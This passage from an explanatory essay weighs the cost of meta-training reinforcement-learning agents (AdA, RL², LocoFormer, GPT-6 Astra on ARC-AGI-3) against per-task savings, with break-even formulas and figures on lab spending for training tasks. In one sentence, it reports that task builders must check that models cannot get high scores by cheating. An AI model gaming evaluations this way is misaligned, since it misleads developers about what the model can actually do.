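With numbers close to AdA's, C is 100 billion steps and c is 4,000. If an ordinary agent needs 100 million steps per task, the meta-trained agent has used less experience in total, including its advance training, after about 1,000 tasks. Halving c to 2,000 would lower this number by less than one task. When adaptation is already this fast, speeding it up saves almost no experience overall, though it may matter to someone waiting for the agent to learn.

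The value of c₀ matters far more. The table keeps C and c the same and takes c₀ from tasks of very different difficulty. AdA can't do these tasks, so the examples only give a sense of scale.

| Steps to learn one task from scratch (c₀) | Example | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | An Atari game, with EfficientZero's budget | About 1 million |
| 300,000 | Reaching a hidden goal on a flat plane | About 340,000 |
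| 50 million | An Atari game, with DQN's budget | 2,000 |
| 100 million | Turning objects in a robot hand, from camera images | 1,000 |
| 1.5 billion | Some of Vintix II's tasks for two robot hands | 67 |

(The second row is a rough reading of Beck and colleagues, who put the cost of such a task at hundreds of thousands of interactions.)

Replacing DQN with EfficientZero as the baseline raises the break-even point from 2,000 tasks to about a million, so progress in ordinary reinforcement learning can make meta-training harder to justify. But the outer loop also uses ordinary reinforcement learning, so a better algorithm there would reduce the amount of advance training, C, as well.

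The formula gives no useful number in two extreme cases. On bandits, UCB1 needs no training and did about as well as RL², so c₀ is no larger than c and the savings never make up for the advance training. If a task's reward is so sparse that an ordinary agent never finds it, c₀ is unlimited, and a meta-trained agent that can solve the task makes up for its advance training immediately.

### What RL² and AdA used

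| System | Steps of advance training | Steps on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| RL², bandits | Up to 250 million | 10 to 500 |
| RL², random tabular tasks | Up to 2.5 billion | 100 to 1,000 |
| RL², small mazes | Up to 250 million | Up to 500 in two attempts |
| AdA, single-player | 100 billion, plus 25 billion for its teacher | Up to 3,900 in 13 attempts |
| AdA, with two-player tasks | 70 billion, plus 22 billion for its teacher | Up to 3,900 in 13 attempts |

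Each RL² figure is the maximum number of weight updates times the amount of data per update. Duan and colleagues don't give a unit for that data, so the table's unit, time steps, is an assumption.

The steps reported for AdA's training are almost certainly its own decisions, which it makes 7.5 times a second, on every fourth frame of the simulation. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses "steps" and "frames" interchangeably when it describes training. For instance, the teacher's help lasts for 4 billion steps in one passage and 4 billion frames in another. But the paper estimates total computation by multiplying the computation needed to run the network once by the number of steps, and the network runs once per decision.

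On that reading, AdA played for about 420 years, or nearly 530 including its teacher's training. If the steps were instead frames of the simulation, the total including the teacher would be about 130 years. AdA adapts to a new task in at most 8 minutes and 40 seconds.

When c₀ is 100 million, the teacher's share raises the break-even point from 1,000 tasks to 1,250. DeepMind tested the single-player AdA on 1,030 held-out tasks. Even if someone had needed all of them solved, AdA would have been 220 tasks short of the break-even point.

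The full amount of training was probably higher, because the 100 billion steps probably leave out the tasks that AdA played only so that the curriculum could assess them. DeepMind also compared 18 combinations of settings for the curriculum. Failed runs add to the total too. On the version of Harlow's task described earlier, 43% of runs succeeded, so a designer would have needed 2.3 runs on average to get one good agent. On the other hand, DeepMind chose to train AdA for 100 billion steps, which doesn't mean AdA needed that many to become useful. It was still improving after five weeks.

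### A step in a simulator and a step on a robot

The formula treats all steps as equal, but a step on a physical robot can cost far more than one in a simulator. If the advance training is simulated and the new tasks are real, the break-even point becomes

N = C / (k × (c₀ − c)),

where k is the cost of a real step divided by the cost of a simulated one. With k at 1,000 and the original values for the rest, the training pays for itself after a single task.

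AdA's training would be almost impossible without a simulator. DeepMind collected 420 years of play in four weeks, which is equivalent to running about 5,500 worlds at normal speed. A laboratory with 100 robots running without a break would need more than four years to collect as much, and someone would have to reset the objects after every attempt.

XLand-MiniGrid runs so fast that one graphics processor could simulate ten times AdA's total number of steps in less than 12 days, but an agent trained there learns to adapt to two-dimensional grids.

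A good simulator also weakens the case for meta-training, because the designer can use it to train an ordinary agent on each new task. Both methods then train on simulated steps, so k is 1 again. Meta-training keeps its advantage when nobody can simulate the particular task in advance, as with a customer's kitchen or a robot with a newly damaged leg.

### Counting computation instead of experience

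DeepMind published estimates of the arithmetic operations per step for each size of AdA. The single-player version used about 17.6 billion operations to choose an action and about 3.2 billion to learn from the result. Over 100 billion steps, that comes to roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, about 84% of them used to choose actions.

The teacher added 25% to the experience but only about 5% to the computation, because its network was much smaller. An ordinary agent that learns a single task could also use a small network. If that agent were the teacher's size and needed 100 million steps per task, AdA would break even on computation after about 5,500 tasks and on steps after 1,250.

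DeepMind trained the teacher for about one week and AdA for about four, using 64 of Google's TPUv3 processors. LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation to train as a controller for one robot, so it would save computation only if it replaced separate controllers for more than about 500 robots. That number seems achievable for a company that sells robots of many designs, but not for a laboratory with three robots.

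### Running a trained model can also be expensive

AdA's small network costs very little to run for nine minutes, but a frontier language model may reason at length before every move, so c can be large when measured in money even if it is small when measured in actions. The table shows the average cost per game for each of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Cost per game, standard harness | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
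|---|---|---|
| None | $905 | $426 |
| Low | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | $874 | $351 |
| High | $740 | $342 |
| Extra high | $678 | $330 |
| Maximum | $475 | $315 |

Surprisingly, the highest reasoning setting was the cheapest with both harnesses, presumably because a model that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves. Better memory also cut the cost. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved with both harnesses.

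People cost less, about $13 per game attempted. That figure assumes pay of $115 for a 90-minute session, though ARC Prize's earlier account of the human testing gives about $130. Because people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, each completed game cost about $35 to $39, including the $5 bonus. Astra completed nearly all of its games, at about nine times the cost per completed game. The gap may be smaller on the semi-private games, because they are harder and people probably finish them less often.

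In money, then, c is larger than c₀, and no number of ARC-AGI-3 games would repay Astra's training. The price of running Astra would have to fall about tenfold first. (What OpenAI charges presumably already covers part of the training cost, so adding all of C on top would count some of it twice.)

ARC Prize also compares the cost of a model with that of a human brain, which it puts at about 0.07 cents per game. The human figure covers only electricity, while the model's is a full commercial price that also covers hardware and staff. The comparison also leaves out the person's own advance training, since every tester arrived with decades of experience.

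### What laboratories pay for training tasks

Language-model developers also have to buy or build tasks for reinforcement learning. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, mostly from AI laboratories or companies that build training environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but an especially complex programming task could cost $20,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

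The environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task is similar to that of the task itself.

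The largest reported figure is for planned spending. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all $1 billion went on tasks at the usual $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. AdA's pool held 25 billion tasks, which would cost $5 trillion at $200 each. DeepMind could make so many because a program assembled them all from the same few kinds of parts.

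Training on a task may cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts per task, uses 500,000 tokens on each and pays $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

If the developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells training environments and uses this figure to argue that labs should pay for better ones, so its assumptions deserve some suspicion. But Barber and Denain also conclude that computation is the larger expense. They cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

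Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal about 6% of its computing bill, although the bill also covers running Claude for customers.

The supply of tasks depends on more than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the hardest part was making more tasks without lowering their quality, because someone has to check that models can't get high scores by cheating and manage the experts who write the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it, so AI that writes code may not remove the bottleneck.

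Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, because the model then has little left to learn from it. Each stronger model therefore needs harder tasks, so part of C is a recurring expense.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

Beck and colleagues write that meta-learning needs more data in advance and performs worse on unfamiliar tasks. They consider the extra data worthwhile when an agent has to adapt often, because the advance training happens only once.

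Language models are the strongest case for this argument because millions of people can use the same one. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion on a model that saves its users $1 per task over the next best option. The savings equal the spending after 20 billion tasks, or 200 days if 100 million people each use the model for one task a day. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 was well above its spending on computing, so customers evidently have a lot of use for its models.

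However, that revenue doesn't show that training for fast adaptation pays for itself, because customers also pay for what a model already knows, and a developer would do most of the pretraining anyway. A fairer test compares the extra cost of teaching a model to learn from its attempts with the extra savings from that ability. LaMer's doubled training time is a modest addition if the model has already been through expensive pretraining. On Webshop, the extra training helped only users who would let the model try more than once, because its first attempts were worse.

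Developers also have limited time to recover the cost of training a model. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on ARC Prize's leaderboard 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Developers can reuse environments and some of the earlier training in a new version, but they have only months to recover the cost of whatever they must repeat.

Reuse does less about Beck and colleagues' second cost. Suppose fast adaptation works on only a fraction p of the tasks that people bring, and the agent has to learn the others from scratch after a failed try. The average cost per task is then c + (1 − p)c₀, and the break-even point becomes

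N = C / (p × c₀ − c).

With the original numbers, the break-even point rises from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 when p, the chance that a try succeeds, is 0.5, and to about 10,000 when p is 0.1. Trying an existing agent is still nearly always worthwhile, because a failed try wastes only 4,000 steps, compared with the 100 million needed to train from scratch. But this assumes someone notices the failure. If an unreliable judge approves the result, nobody retrains from scratch, and whoever relies on the result is left with the mistake.
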